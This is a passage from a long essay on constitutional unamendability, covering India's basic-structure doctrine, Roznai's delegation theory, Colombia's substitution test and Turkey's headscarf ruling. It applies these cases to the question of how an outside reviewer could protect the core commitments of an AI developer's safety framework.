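The government had asked the Court to save Article 31C by reading limits into it, as Germany's Constitutional Court had done with the wiretapping amendment of 1968. The Indian majority refused. It said one must "take the Parliament at its word", above all when Parliament is amending the constitution, and that no court had ever read an amendment to mean the opposite of its wording. The judges also did not wait for the government to abuse the new provision, because the amendment permitted violations as soon as it took effect.

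### How judges measure the damage

By the 2000s Parliament had put 284 statutes in the Ninth Schedule, many of them unconnected with land. In *I.R. Coelho v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007), Chief Justice Sabharwal wrote for a unanimous bench of nine judges that Parliament could not grant immunity at will, and that courts could review any statute added after April 24, 1973, the date of *Kesavananda*, for damage to the basic structure.

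*Coelho* used two tests for damage. The identity test, also called the "essence of right" test, comes from *M. Nagaraj* (2006), a case about quotas for promotion in government jobs. Under this test, a judge asks whether the principle behind a right, such as equality, survives the change, even if Parliament has altered the detailed rules. Under the stricter rights test, the judge looks at a law's actual effect on the particular rights it infringes. *Coelho* held that the identity test is too forgiving when an amendment exempts a listed statute from all of Part III, and that judges should then use the rights test.

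From these cases one can put together a procedure:

1. Establish what the change does. Its effect and what its wording allows matter, and its form and stated purpose do not.
2. Name the feature at stake and show where the constitution establishes it. Under *Nagaraj*, a principle must already bind the ordinary legislature as law before a judge can ask whether it is so fundamental that it binds the amending power as well.
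3. Ask whether the feature would survive in recognisable form. Parliament may restrict or reorganise it, but may not abolish it or leave only the name.
4. If the change exempts particular laws from fundamental rights, examine each exempted law. Ask which rights it violates, and whether the violation is serious enough to damage the basic structure.
5. Void only the part that does the damage. In *Kesavananda* the judges removed half of Article 31C and left the rest.

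Clause (5) of Article 368 is an easy case. The feature at issue was that the power to amend is limited, and the clause removed every limit. Most cases depend on the third step, where two careful judges can disagree about how much a feature can change before it is destroyed. The fourth step has a close parallel in AI, because a developer could leave its safety framework unchanged and add a list of exempt models. A reviewer would then have to examine the models on the list.

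### The judges' own appointments

The constitution provides that the president appoints senior judges after "consultation" with the chief justice and other judges. In 1993 the Court interpreted this to mean, in effect, that the judges must agree. Since then a "collegium" of the chief justice and the most senior judges has chosen new ones. (Anthropic's board must likewise act "in consultation with" the LTBT on revisions to its safety framework, and nobody has read that phrase so generously.)

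The Ninety-ninth Amendment of 2014 replaced the collegium with a six-member National Judicial Appointments Commission, made up of the chief justice, two other senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". Under the accompanying statute, any two members could block a candidate. Parliament passed the amendment almost unanimously, and more than half the states ratified it. The Court had just finished hearing the challenge when Gautam Bhatia, a constitutional lawyer, wrote *Debating the NJAC* for Legally India in July 2015.

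In October 2015 the Court voided the amendment by four votes to one and restored the collegium. The majority reasoned that judicial independence is a basic feature, that independence requires judges to have the decisive say in appointments, and that the commission took this away because two outsiders could block a candidate whom all three judges supported. Justice Chelameswar, dissenting, accepted that independence is basic but denied that it requires judges to have the decisive say. He also criticised the secrecy of the collegium's records.

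Chelameswar has the stronger legal argument. The second step in the majority's reasoning came from the Court's 1993 judgment, so the judges were treating the Court's earlier interpretation as part of the constitution's unamendable core. They were also deciding who would choose their colleagues.

The majority's decision is easier to defend from history than from the text. The day after *Kesavananda*, the government made Ray, a dissenter, chief justice, passing over three judges who had been in the majority in that case. It passed over Khanna in 1977, after he alone had held that people detained during the Emergency could challenge their detention in court. The government is also the most frequent litigant before these judges. One could accept all this and still think that a commission in which judges held three of the six seats deserved a trial. If a review body's independence is part of the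 protected core of a safety framework, someone else should probably decide disputes about how its members are chosen.

### Missing text and an open list

Critics also object that seven judges invented a rule the drafters could have written but did not. West Germany had adopted its eternity clause only months before India's assembly finished its work, so a model was available. Khanna's reading of "amendment" is a serious answer for the original Article 368. It is less convincing after 1971, when Parliament added the words "addition, variation or repeal" to the article. Defenders must then argue that a limited power cannot enlarge itself.

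H. M. Seervai, who argued Kerala's side in *Kesavananda*, told the judges that the test was too vague for Parliament to follow. Sikri replied that legal ideas such as negligence and reasonableness work well even though nobody can define them in advance. But courts have settled the meaning of "negligence" over centuries of ordinary cases, while amendments that threaten the basic structure are rare. Seervai later changed his mind and defended the doctrine, largely because of what Parliament had done during the Emergency.

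The vagueness has done less harm than he feared, because the Court seldom uses the power. It has struck down all or part of fewer than ten amendments on this ground. A more practical difficulty is that people cannot learn what is protected by reading the constitution, because the protected core is set out across decades of long judgments in English. ThePrint reported that the Court first published a Hindi translation of *Kesavananda* in 2023, fifty years after the ruling.

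In 1978 Parliament came close to writing a list of core features into the constitution. The government that succeeded Gandhi's proposed requiring a referendum for any amendment that would impair the constitution's secular or democratic character, abridge fundamental rights, prejudice free elections or compromise the independence of the judiciary. The upper house, where Gandhi's party was still strong, rejected the clause.

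### The doctrine in 2025 and 2026

The doctrine remains settled law in India, and courts elsewhere, including Kenya's, have adopted or rejected versions of it. The Court last applied it to a major amendment in 2022, when it upheld by three votes to two a quota in jobs and colleges for poorer people outside the groups that already had quotas. The constitution had 106 amendments in November 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *'Living document'* (2026). The latest dates from 2023, so the judges have had no newer amendment to review.

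Politicians have continued to attack the basic-structure doctrine. Jagdeep Dhankhar, then India's vice-president, said in 2023 that he did not accept the *Kesavananda* ruling, and he said in April 2025 that the constitution places no authority above Parliament. Chief Justice B. R. Gavai answered in June 2025 that the constitution is supreme, and that Parliament can amend it but cannot alter its basic structure. That month, a leader of the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation close to the governing party, called for a debate on whether "secular" and "socialist" should stay in the preamble.

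Two government bills could be the next test. One would hold national and state elections at the same time, and the other would remove ministers, including the prime minister, who spend thirty days in custody on serious charges. Opponents argue that both would damage the basic structure. Neither had become law by November 2026, and in the 2024 election the governing alliance did not win the two-thirds majority it would need to pass them alone.

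The 2015 judgment is also being challenged. In November 2025 the new chief justice, Surya Kant, told a lawyer that the Court would consider a petition to revive the appointments commission. Another case has been before a five-judge bench since 2023 and seems to be undecided. It is about whether Parliament may keep extending the reservation of legislative seats, which the constitution originally limited to ten years.

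Kerala's land laws are in dispute again, but this time the doctrine might be used to defend land reform instead of to challenge it. In the Malayalam magazine Keraleeyam, R. Sunil (2026) asks whether the doctrine could stop the state government from changing its land reform law to help plantation owners. That would be difficult, because the Court said again in 2024 that judges cannot strike down an ordinary statute merely for violating the basic structure.

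In Governance Now's *The Constitution cannot be altered* (2026), Abhay Oka, who retired from the Court in 2025, made the large claim that *Kesavananda* is the "one judgment that has saved democracy in India". The Court did protect itself and the electoral system on paper, but it also let Gandhi keep her seat in 1975 and failed to protect the people she had detained in 1976. Voters removed her in 1977. The Court decided *Minerva Mills* in 1980, when it was much safer to rule against her amendments.

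Some of the current concern is about the judges. *How constitutional democracies die quietly* (Mahajir, 2026) argues that Chief Justice Kant's call for a "Swadeshi", or homegrown, jurisprudence threatens India's constitutional liberalism. Judges who shared his outlook could keep the basic-structure doctrine but interpret "secularism" or "equality" more narrowly, without any constitutional amendment.

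## Why would a correctly adopted amendment be invalid?

India's Parliament passed the Forty-second Amendment with the majorities that the constitution required, and the Supreme Court voided part of it anyway. German judges can cite a written clause when they review an amendment. Judges without one have to show that the legislature never had the power to make the change, however many members voted for it. The fullest argument for this comes from Roznai:

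1. The people hold constituent power and use it to make a constitution.
2. Through the constitution, they delegate a smaller power to amend it, usually to a parliament.
3. A delegate may not destroy the instrument that gives it its power.
4. A constitution that has lost its basic principles is a different constitution, even if most of its text survives.

If all four claims hold, an amendment that removes a basic principle exceeds the amending power and has no legal force.

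### From Sieyès to Roznai

Abbé Sieyès, a political writer of the French Revolution, distinguished constituent power, the power to make a constitution, from the constituted powers that a constitution creates, such as legislatures and courts. He thought the nation existed before any constitution and that no constitution could bind it. The power to amend has features of both. Like constituent power, it makes constitutional rules and can reorganise every branch of government, but the constitution creates it and sets its procedure.

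In the debates over the French constitution of 1791, the deputy Barnave argued that a constitution could regulate partial changes to itself but could not predict or control its total replacement, because the right to replace it belonged to the nation. Carl Schmitt later drew a similar line based on what an amendment changed. He held that an amending body could rewrite individual provisions but could not, for example, turn a republic into a monarchy.

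Roznai combines the two by comparing the amending body to a trustee, who controls property but may use it only for the purposes of the trust. The amending body's purpose is to amend the constitution, so even an amending clause with no stated limits does not authorise replacing it. The comparison also explains why a new amendment does not prevail over the older text just by being newer, as a new statute does over an old one, because the older text came from a higher authority.

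It follows that an amending body cannot make its own additions unamendable, because it has no authority over how the same power is used later. In 1861 the US Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery. On Roznai's view, a later ordinary amendment could have removed it. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer's board added a protected core to its safety framework by an ordinary revision, the next ordinary revision could delete it.

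### Did the people ever delegate anything?

Many constitutions did not come from the people in any obvious sense. Roznai himself mentions Germany and Japan after 1945, where foreign powers shaped the process. *On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability* (Acar, 2017) argues that the theory must therefore choose which foundings count. If only democratic ones do, constituent power has limits after all, and somebody must judge whether a given founding met them. If any founding counts, judges may end up protecting the wishes of whoever led a coup.

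A founding core can also be indefensible. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert points out that the original US Constitution shielded the slave trade from amendment for two decades. A constitution that rival groups wrote as a compromise may have no coherent core. Acar doubts that property rights ever belonged to India's constitutional identity, since the constitution's drafters were trying to satisfy both socialists and economic liberals.

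The problem gets worse with time, because the people who ratified an old constitution are dead and the people who now live under it never gave anyone instructions. Thomas Jefferson thought it absurd for the dead to rule the living through a constitution. Roznai could reply that each generation adopts the constitution by continuing to live under it, but then that generation's support for an amendment ought to count as well.

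The theory is fair to people alive today only if they have some practical way to use their constituent power. Acar objects that Roznai offers no such way, because he places that power outside the law. The objection is strong in India, where the constitution provides only for amendment, but weaker in Colombia, where it provides for a constituent assembly.

### Does delegation imply a limit?

The Turkish scholar Kemal Gözler accepts that the amending power derives from the constitution, but thinks only the formal conditions in the text bind it. That seems right about delegation in general. An owner can authorise an agent to sell a house as well as to repair it, so the agent's power depends on the instructions, and some amending clauses are very broad. Roznai answers that even an unlimited delegation has some purpose, and that nobody empowers an agent to amend a document in order to have it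 abolished.

His answer works fairly well against an amendment that abolishes the whole constitution. It works less well for basic principles, because a judge must first decide which principles are basic. Adrienne Stone (2018) argues that Roznai has shown unamendability to be conceptually possible but not a necessary consequence of constitutionalism. She is probably right. A people can create a limited or an unlimited amending power, and finding out which they created takes evidence about the particular constitution. India's Justice Khanna used such evidence when he relied on the ordinary meaning of "amend".

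Albert objects instead that ranking some provisions above others weakens a constitution's authority, which he thinks should apply equally and predictably to everyone. Roznai replies that he looks for the principles that connect the provisions rather than ranking them one by one. He also reports that Albert, who often opposes unamendability on democratic grounds, has accepted that the democratic rights in the US First Amendment must count as informally unamendable for that constitution to stay coherent. So the two may disagree less about whether any limits exist than about how many there are and who should enforce them.

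Who should enforce the limits is a separate question, and the democratic objection is strongest there. An amendment usually has the support of two-thirds of an elected parliament, and sometimes of a referendum, but judges can void it by a majority vote among themselves. Roznai accepts that a country could leave enforcement to political bodies. He defends judicial enforcement because it protects the people from their agents, by sending fundamental changes to a process with wider public deliberation.

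That defence is weakest when the people are about to vote. James McClellan, an American critic, wrote that the people may use the amendment procedure "to make fools of themselves". Roznai agrees that they may make fools of themselves, but not through that procedure. He also thinks that an amendment with popular participation has a better claim to legitimacy than one a legislature passes alone. Acar warns that governments can exploit this. In April 2017 a slim majority of Turkish voters approved a presidential system that, in his view, nearly obliterated the separation of powers by giving the president so much power.

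### Can an amending rule amend itself?

There is also a logical argument against some amendments, which does not depend on any theory of the people. The Danish jurist Alf Ross asked what happens when a legislature uses an amending clause to change that same clause. Suppose the clause makes an amendment valid only if two-thirds of parliament approve, and two-thirds then approve a new clause that requires a simple majority. Ross set out the change as a deduction:

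- An amendment is valid only if two-thirds approve it.
- Two-thirds have approved a rule that a simple majority is enough.
- Therefore, an amendment is valid if a simple majority approves it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a sound deduction. Ross concluded that the new clause could not get its validity from the old one. He instead assumed an unwritten, unchangeable rule under which people must obey the authority that the old clause sets up until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor.

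Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that self-amendment is contradictory but denies that this makes it unlawful. He found that 47 of the 50 US states had done it, with little controversy among lawyers. He therefore rejects the idea that legal change works like deduction. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he holds that a rule is valid because officials and the public accept it. Hart noted that a court can acquire authority in the same way, after exercising that authority.

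Neither view gives much support to unamendable rules. Ross's unwritten rule would require people to obey any successor, including a dictator whom the old authority had properly named. Suber argues that paradox is acceptable in law but rules that nobody can ever change are not. The argument about authority in *Minerva Mills* remains, but logic cannot establish its premise that the amending power was limited to begin with.

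### Colombia's substitution test

Colombia's 1991 constitution has no eternity clause, and it lets the Constitutional Court review amendments only for procedural defects. *More on Colombian Constitutional Court* (2010) summarises how the Court got around this restriction in 2003. The Court reasoned that Congress may amend or repeal any provision, but that only the people can adopt a new constitution, for example through a constituent assembly. If Congress uses the amendment procedure to replace the constitution, it exceeds its competence, and the Court must say so. Critics object that the Court can only detect such a defect by examining an amendment's content, which the constitution seems to forbid.

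Ramelli (2021), in *Luces y sombras del ejercicio del test de sustitución en Colombia*, sets out the resulting test, which the Court had put into its three-part form by 2010:

1. **Major premise.** The judges identify a defining element of the constitution that the amendment may have replaced. They must describe it in the form that Colombia's constitution gives it, not as a general ideal, and a single existing article is not enough.
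2. **Minor premise.** They interpret what the amendment does.
3. **Conclusion.** They compare the two, and then uphold the amendment, uphold it subject to a particular interpretation, or void it.

The Court has never set a final list of defining elements. Those it has recognized include democracy, the separation of powers, judicial independence, appointment to public jobs on merit, and the state's duty to prosecute grave violations of human rights.

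The test became famous through President Álvaro Uribe's attempts to stay in office. In 2004 Congress ended a ban on immediate re-election that dated from 1910. The Court upheld this change in 2005 but repeatedly described it as re-election "for one time only". Benítez-R. (2022), in *La limitación al poder presidencial en Colombia*, sees this as deliberate strategy. Uribe was very popular, and some of his allies had spoken of civil disobedience if the judges blocked him. The Court avoided a fight it would probably have lost and left itself wording it could rely on later.

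After Uribe won a second term, his supporters organised a petition, and in 2009 Congress passed a law calling a referendum on whether a president who had served two terms could serve a third. In judgment C-141 of February 2010, the Court voided the law by seven votes to two.

The substitution test was only part of the court's reasoning. In Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010), the judges objected to the petition campaign, whose organisers had spent more than six times the legal limit and accepted individual donations almost thirty times the permitted size. They also objected to how Congress handled the proposal. The petition would have allowed a former president to return after a break, but after the lower house had finished its debates, a Senate committee changed this to an immediate third term. The lower house had also met in a special session about eighteen hours before the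 official gazette published the decree that called it.

Last, the Court found that the amendment was a substitution, meaning that it would replace the constitution rather than reform it. For its major premise, the Court named the separation of powers with its checks and balances, alternation in office with fixed terms, equality, and the principle that laws should be general rather than made for particular people. For the minor premise, it considered how a third term would affect those elements. Benítez-R. reports that the judges examined how the first re-election had weakened the checks on the president, and found that two or more consecutive re-elections were almost unknown in other countries. A third term would have kept one president in power for twelve years. Constitutional judges serve for eight, and their independence partly depends on outlasting the politicians who choose them.

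Because the procedural defects were enough to void the law, the substitution finding is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Uribe's supporters did learn from it, though, that a properly run second attempt would also fail.

### How Colombia received the ruling

Uribe said that rulers in a state governed by law must accept judicial decisions, and he stepped aside. His government had recently appointed some of the judges, so observers had not been confident that the Court would rule against him. According to Benítez-R., the country celebrated the ruling and the Court's prestige rose, even though much of the public had wanted Uribe to stay. He adds that no other court since 2000 had stopped a head of state from extending his time in office by amendment.

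He doesn't think the doctrine achieved this by itself. By 2010 the Conservative party, Catholic Church representatives and some members of Uribe's own government opposed a third term, and nobody was threatening to disobey the Court. The judges had much the same doctrine in 2005, when the political elite was united, and chose not to use it against Uribe. A reviewer of safety frameworks could likewise expect its rulings to matter most when people inside the company already disagree.

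The main democratic criticism is that the Court stopped the people from voting on their own constitution. Benítez-R. answers that democracy also requires the institutions that make it possible, such as the separation of powers, and that the people had never freely asked for a referendum because illegal money had tainted the petition. The point about money is strong, but it supports only the procedural ruling. If the campaign had been clean, the Court would have had to tell a majority of voters that they could extend a presidency only by calling a constituent assembly. That position would be defensible because the assembly was a real option, but it would have been much harder to explain to them.

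The doctrine did not stop Colombia from amending its constitution. By Ramelli's count, Congress passed 17 amendments in the eleven years before the 2003 ruling and 35 in the seventeen years after it. He worries more about the Court's reach. In 2017 it upheld most of the amendment that set up the institutions of the peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, but voided eleven parts, including the special peace tribunal's power to try civilians who were not state agents. Ramelli finds it strange that the judges were so strict about temporary measures meant to end a war, particularly as nobody had filed a complaint against those measures.

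In 2015 Congress banned presidential re-election again and provided that only a constituent assembly, or a referendum started by citizens' petition, could lift the ban. Congress now agreed with the Court on the substance, but it had used the amending power to limit that same power, which under Roznai's theory it could not do.

### Who founded a safety framework?

No people, in Sieyès's sense, founds a safety framework. But whoever holds the closest equivalent of a people's founding authority can release the company from its promise, and a reviewer could not overrule them.

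At a company such as Anthropic, the board approves the framework and every revision to it, so it is the obvious candidate for holder of the constituent power. It would then hold both the constituent and the amending power, and the delegation argument would fail because no separate body had delegated the power to amend. A reviewer would have only the authority that the board chose to give it, and the board could take that authority back by the same kind of vote.

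Founders have a better claim if they started the company around a promise about safety. A reviewer acting in their name would try to establish what they originally meant, much as some judges interpret a constitution by its drafters' intentions. But a company's founders, unlike most constitutional drafters, are usually alive and may well be running it. If they said they had changed their minds, the reviewer would have no basis for preferring their original views.

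The delegation argument fits shareholders best. In an ordinary company (Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, is an exception), they elect the directors, who must use their powers for proper purposes. A reviewer could therefore plausibly hold directors to a promise that the shareholders had endorsed. But a shareholder vote could cure any breach, and shareholders gain from the sales that a looser framework would allow. A reviewer acting for them would thus protect the promise mainly against directors who wanted to weaken it without asking them.

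Employees who joined because of the promise did not create the framework, but many relied on it when they gave up other jobs. That makes them look more like parties to a bargain than holders of constituent power. Their reliance could justify giving them notice, a vote, or the right to leave without losing unvested shares when the company weakens its commitments. It would hardly justify voiding a revision that most of them supported. The workforce also changes quickly, so the people who relied on a 2023 promise may be a small minority three years later. This is an acute form of Acar's problem of the changing principal.

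The public has the strongest moral claim, because it bears the risk of a catastrophe and has no say in the decision. But a company builds AI models under the general freedom to do business, not under a mandate from the public that it could exceed. Legislators could create such a mandate by statute, and the reviewer would then be a public authority with power over every developer the statute covered. Without a statute, a reviewer that claimed to speak for the public could not void an amendment, however good its argument. It would also have to say which public it meant, since the people at risk live in every country and no single legislature represents them.

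### Authority by agreement

A company can avoid this question by agreeing to be bound. Suber notes in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that the parties to a contract can replace even a clause that forbids them to revoke it. The contract's authority comes from their agreement, so a new agreement can supersede the old one. A reviewer could also get its authority from a binding agreement, in which the company promises another party that no revision takes effect if the reviewer finds that it damages the protected core.

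The agreement could settle in advance much of what constitutional judges have had to infer. It could name the core, or set out how the reviewer should find it, and adopt a version of Colombia's test. The reviewer would describe the commitment as this company made it, establish what the revision would allow in practice, and then decide whether the commitment survives. The agreement could also specify what happens to a model that the company has already released under a void revision.

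This mostly answers the democratic objection, because the reviewer would be overruling a company that had agreed to the arrangement, not an elected parliament. Later directors might still complain that their predecessors had bound them, but the leases, loans and supply contracts they inherit bind them in the same way.

Suber's point also shows that this approach is limited, because the parties can always release each other. If the company's only agreement is with the reviewer, the two can cancel it, and a reviewer that depends on the company for its fees may not resist for long. The company therefore needs a counterparty that would lose something by releasing it, such as a large customer that bought the model because of the promise, or a group of rival developers that made the same promise in return. Contract, trust and company law would determine how firmly these arrangements held. But the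 choice of counterparty comes first, because the company would need that party's consent to give up the core, just as Roznai's theory requires the consent of the people.

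## Should the core be listed in advance or inferred by the reviewer?

A company that submits to an outside reviewer has to decide what the reviewer protects. It can list the commitments in advance, as Germany's drafters did in Article 79(3), or adopt a general standard and let the reviewer infer the core from the whole document, as India's judges did on their own initiative. A list appeals to companies, which want to know where they stand, and to anyone who worries about giving a reviewer too much power. But constitutional lists have provided less certainty, and limited reviewers less, than one might expect.

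### How common are lists, and what do they protect?

Drafters have increasingly listed what cannot be amended. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, found unamendable provisions in 17 percent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those adopted between 1945 and 1988, and 53 percent of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. These figures count constitutions with such provisions whether or not any court can enforce them.

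In Europe the most common item is the republican form of government, which 22 constitutions made unamendable between 1798 and 2015. Fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law are also common. Other items reflect the politics of the time. Albania's 1925 constitution banned any return to monarchy. Three years later its president made himself king and used the ban on amendment to protect the monarchy instead. He also made Tirana the permanent capital.

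Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, had one of the longest lists of protected principles ever. Its 15 items included collective ownership of the main means of production. This became awkward after Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986, so in 1989 parliament amended the list itself and replaced the item with a mixed economy. Nobody asked the constitutional court to rule on the change. Roznai rejects such changes because he thinks every list implicitly protects itself. That is the better reading of most lists, but here it would have tied Portugal to the economic program of one revolutionary year, which should not have been listed.

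### How often have European courts enforced them?

Michael Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examines 114 decisions by the supreme and constitutional courts of all European countries between 1945 and 2016. In 28 of them, about a quarter, a court relied on an entrenchment clause to void an amendment. Most of the 28 came from Central and Eastern Europe, including Turkey, after 1990. Hein judged that only about a third of the 28 rulings protected something essential, such as democracy or human rights, from a real threat. He concluded that the majority illegitimately restricted democratic self-rule and that these clauses are not an effective defence of democracy.

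A companion paper, Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments*, covers a wider set of 153 rulings from the same period. Courts mostly showed restraint, but most of the rulings that voided amendments were again "democracy-adverse". The pattern was mainly explained by how democratic the country was, how politicised the appointment of its judges was, and how fragmented its party system was. Hein calls eternity clauses a catalyst for judicial activism because in most cases they gave claimants a basis for their challenge and the court a basis for its review.

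These results count against listing the core in advance, but they depend on Hein's own judgment of which amendments were dangerous. Someone who feared for Turkish secularism would classify some of the rulings differently. The results also leave out amendments that governments never proposed because a clause stood in the way, and they include some clauses that make amendment harder without forbidding it.

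The figures also don't establish whether an implied core works better, because European courts had hardly tried one by 2016. Garlicki and Roznai identify a Slovak ruling of January 2019 as the first in Europe to void an amendment for violating an implied core. Slovakia's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Constitutional Court found an implicit core of democracy and the rule of law, and struck down an amendment on security clearances for judges and judicial candidates. Hein's three factors suggest that who appoints a reviewer may matter at least as much as how the drafters define the core.

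### Turkey's headscarf ruling

In February 2008, Turkey's parliament tried to end a ban on headscarves in universities by amending the constitution. One amendment extended the duty of equal treatment to the use of public services, and the other added a rule that nobody may be denied higher education for a reason not expressly written in law. Neither mentioned headscarves or religion, and they passed with 411 votes out of 550, far more than the required three-fifths.

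The Turkish constitution, as written, combines a short list of protected provisions with a weak reviewer. Article 4 bars parliament from amending, or even proposing to amend, the republic as the form of state, the republic's characteristics (secularism among them), and matters such as the flag, the official language and the capital. Article 148 limits the Constitutional Court to reviewing the form of an amendment, meaning whether enough members proposed it, whether enough voted for it, and whether parliament observed the ban on rushed debate.

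The Court (Anayasa Mahkemesi, 2008) voided both amendments in June. It reasoned that parliament's power to amend comes from the constitution, so parliament can use it only within the constitution's limits. Checking whether enough members had proposed an amendment therefore included checking whether the proposal was valid, and no number of signatures could validate a proposal that Article 4 forbade. The Court also reasoned that Article 4 had to forbid indirect changes to the protected articles, because parliament could amend other articles to the same effect. It relied on the parliamentary record to find that the amendments were meant to let students cover their heads for religious reasons. JURIST's *Turkish Constitutional Court publishes decision on headscarf ban* (2008) quotes a translation in which the Court found that ending the ban would indirectly make the republic's basic features "nonfunctional".

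Two of the eleven judges, Haşim Kılıç and Sacit Adalı, denied that the Court had the power to review the amendments in this way. Roznai and Yolcu (2012) agree in *An unconstitutional constitutional amendment*. They accept that parliament's amending power is limited, but argue that the Court could review only procedure and that the amendments did not infringe secularism anyway. Their criticism is damaging because Roznai is one of the leading defenders of limits on amendment.

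The Court's rule against indirect change is the easiest part of the ruling to defend. Without such a rule, parliament could leave the word "secular" in place and set up religious courts in another article. The Court's last step, concluding that letting students wear headscarves would disable secularism, is weak because it needed much more evidence than a statement of purpose.

This was also the second time the Court had enlarged a list. The 1961 constitution protected only the republican form of state. In seven rulings between 1970 and 1977, the Court extended this protection to the republic's characteristics and refused to allow even the smallest departure from them. The drafters of the 1982 constitution wrote the longer list into the text.

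More recently the Court has moved the other way, though the list has not changed. The Turkish scholar Ergun Özbudun, cited by Garlicki and Roznai, finds that the Court now shows restraint even towards highly controversial amendments, and attributes this partly to the governing party's control of the judiciary. Universities largely stopped enforcing the headscarf ban after 2010, under pressure from the state's higher-education council and without any constitutional amendment. *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability* (Contiades and Fotiadou, 2019) describes a general tendency for change to happen by other means when formal amendment is blocked.

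### Where the two designs differ

A list is more predictable only to the extent that its wording is concrete. Contiades and Fotiadou point out that many lists consist of abstract ideas, such as fundamental rights or the form of government, and that the judges who interpret these ideas end up deciding what is permanent. A company could reduce this problem by listing specific promises, but the more specific the promises, the more the list leaves out.

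An implied core protects better against threats that nobody foresaw. Thomas Cooley, a nineteenth-century American jurist whom Roznai quotes, thought the framers of the US Constitution had not listed such limits on amendment because they seemed too obvious. He wrote that a fruit grower does not need to forbid his servants to graft poisonous sumac onto his apple trees. Listing the core also invites the argument that everything left off the list is open to change.

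A company can get around a list of protected commitments in two main ways. It can repeal the list first, as Portugal did with part of its own, or it can leave the list alone and change something the list depends on. If the reviewer infers the core instead, there is no list to repeal, and the second method is harder because the reviewer looks at the whole document. Neither design deals well with a long series of small changes.

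A reviewer usually gains more power when the core is implied than when it is listed. Garlicki and Roznai argue that a written list lets judges say they are following the constitution's own logic, and that the objection to judges overruling a majority is strongest when the text gives them no basis for doing so. Turkey's judges took a great deal of power even though they had a written list and strict limits on review. But because there was a text, critics could point to where the Court departed from it. Under a general standard, it is much harder to show that a reviewer has gone too far.

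### Mixed designs: Norway, Austria and tiers

Norway's constitution of 1814 contains the oldest unamendable provision still in force. It allows amendments only to particular provisions, and only if they "do not alter the spirit of this Constitution", so whoever applies it has to infer the core. In practice that has been parliament, which can pass an amendment only after an intervening election and by a two-thirds majority. Norwegian courts have apparently never voided an amendment under the clause. The clause may encourage members to think twice, but it is weak protection against a majority that has already made up its mind. A company that promised to respect the "spirit" of its safety framework and interpreted the promise itself would give the framework similarly weak protection.

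Stelzer (2019), in *Limited Constitutional Amendment Powers in Austria?*, explains that an ordinary amendment to Austria's constitution needs only two-thirds of the votes in the lower house, but a "total revision" also needs a referendum. The constitution does not define "total revision". The Constitutional Court takes it to mean a severe change to one of the constitution's basic principles, and has recognised three: democracy, federalism and the *Rechtsstaat*, or state bound by law. The third does not appear in the constitution; the Court added it after the Second World War. Some scholars list as many as thirteen principles.

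In Austria, a ruling against an amendment means only that parliament used the wrong procedure. Stelzer reports the widespread view that joining the European Union required a referendum because it moved lawmaking power away from parliament. Austrians voted on it in 1994. Even a change that gives the people more power, such as letting them pass laws without parliament, can require a referendum.

The Austrian parliament has also used amendments to get round the Court. In the 1980s the Court struck down laws that allowed new businesses only where the market needed them, and parliament re-enacted some of these laws as constitutional provisions. The Court warned that doing this on a large scale would destroy its power of review, but parliament did it one law at a time. Scholars call the result a "creeping total revision", and the Court never found a point at which it could intervene without being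 arbitrary. It acted only in 2001, in a case Stelzer calls exceptional, after parliament had used a single provision to declare all the states' public procurement laws constitutional. The provision removed a whole field of law from review at once, and the Court held that passing it would have required a referendum.

South Africa has a more elaborate version. Most amendments need two-thirds of the National Assembly. Changing the bill of rights also needs the support of six of the nine provinces. Changing the founding values in section 1, such as human dignity and the rule of law, needs 75 percent of the Assembly and six provinces, as does changing the rule that sets this threshold. The legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau call such arrangements tiered constitutional design, and see them as a way to combine flexibility with protection against amendments that undermine democracy. *Constitutional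 Handcuffs* argues that an absolute ban on amendment undermines public participation, and proposes an "entrenchment simulator" that would keep the symbolic value of an eternity clause while still allowing amendment.

Someone still has to decide which tier an amendment belongs in, which can be as hard as deciding whether it damages the core, but a mistake has smaller consequences. If an Austrian court wrongly classifies an amendment as a total revision, parliament can still put it to a referendum, whereas an amendment that the German Constitutional Court wrongly voided under Article 79(3) could lawfully pass only through a new constitution. A safety framework could similarly require a slower procedure and more people's consent for serious revisions. But Stelzer notes that no government would realistically hold a referendum on procurement law, so a demanding tier can work as a ban in practice.

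### Three revisions, two designs

Suppose a company adopts one of the following cores, worded here only for illustration. The listed core has two lines:

- The company will keep capability thresholds for biological weapons and for cyberattacks.
- It will not release a model that crosses a threshold until the safeguards for that threshold are in place.

The general standard has one:

- No revision may remove the essential protection that this framework gives against catastrophic harm.

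The company then proposes three harmful revisions. The table gives the likely outcome if the reviewer reads the list literally.

| Revision | Listed core | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Upheld | Probably voided |
| Redefine "meaningful help" so that no model can cross the biological threshold | Upheld | Voided, if the reviewer checks the numbers |
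| Allow release without full safeguards when a rival has released a similar model | Voided | Uncertain |

The first revision passes under the list because the list does not mention AI research. This omission is easy to make, since Anthropic had no AI research threshold until October 2024 and a list based on its first policy would have had the same gap. A reviewer applying the general standard could void the deletion, but would have to explain why one of the three thresholds is essential. The list can also block an improvement. If the company merged its cyberattack threshold into a stricter one covering every kind of attack on critical infrastructure, a literal reviewer would have to object because there would no longer be a threshold "for cyberattacks".

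For the second revision, suppose a model crosses the biological threshold if it gives novices "meaningful help". The framework defines this as at least doubling the share who complete a key laboratory task. The company changes "doubling" to "a tenfold increase", arguing that small trials give noisy results. If 12 percent of novices succeed without AI, a tenfold increase would be 120 percent, so no model could cross the threshold. Even a model that raised the success rate to 90 percent would need no extra safeguards. Yet the company would still have a biological threshold and still be keeping its promise about models that cross it.

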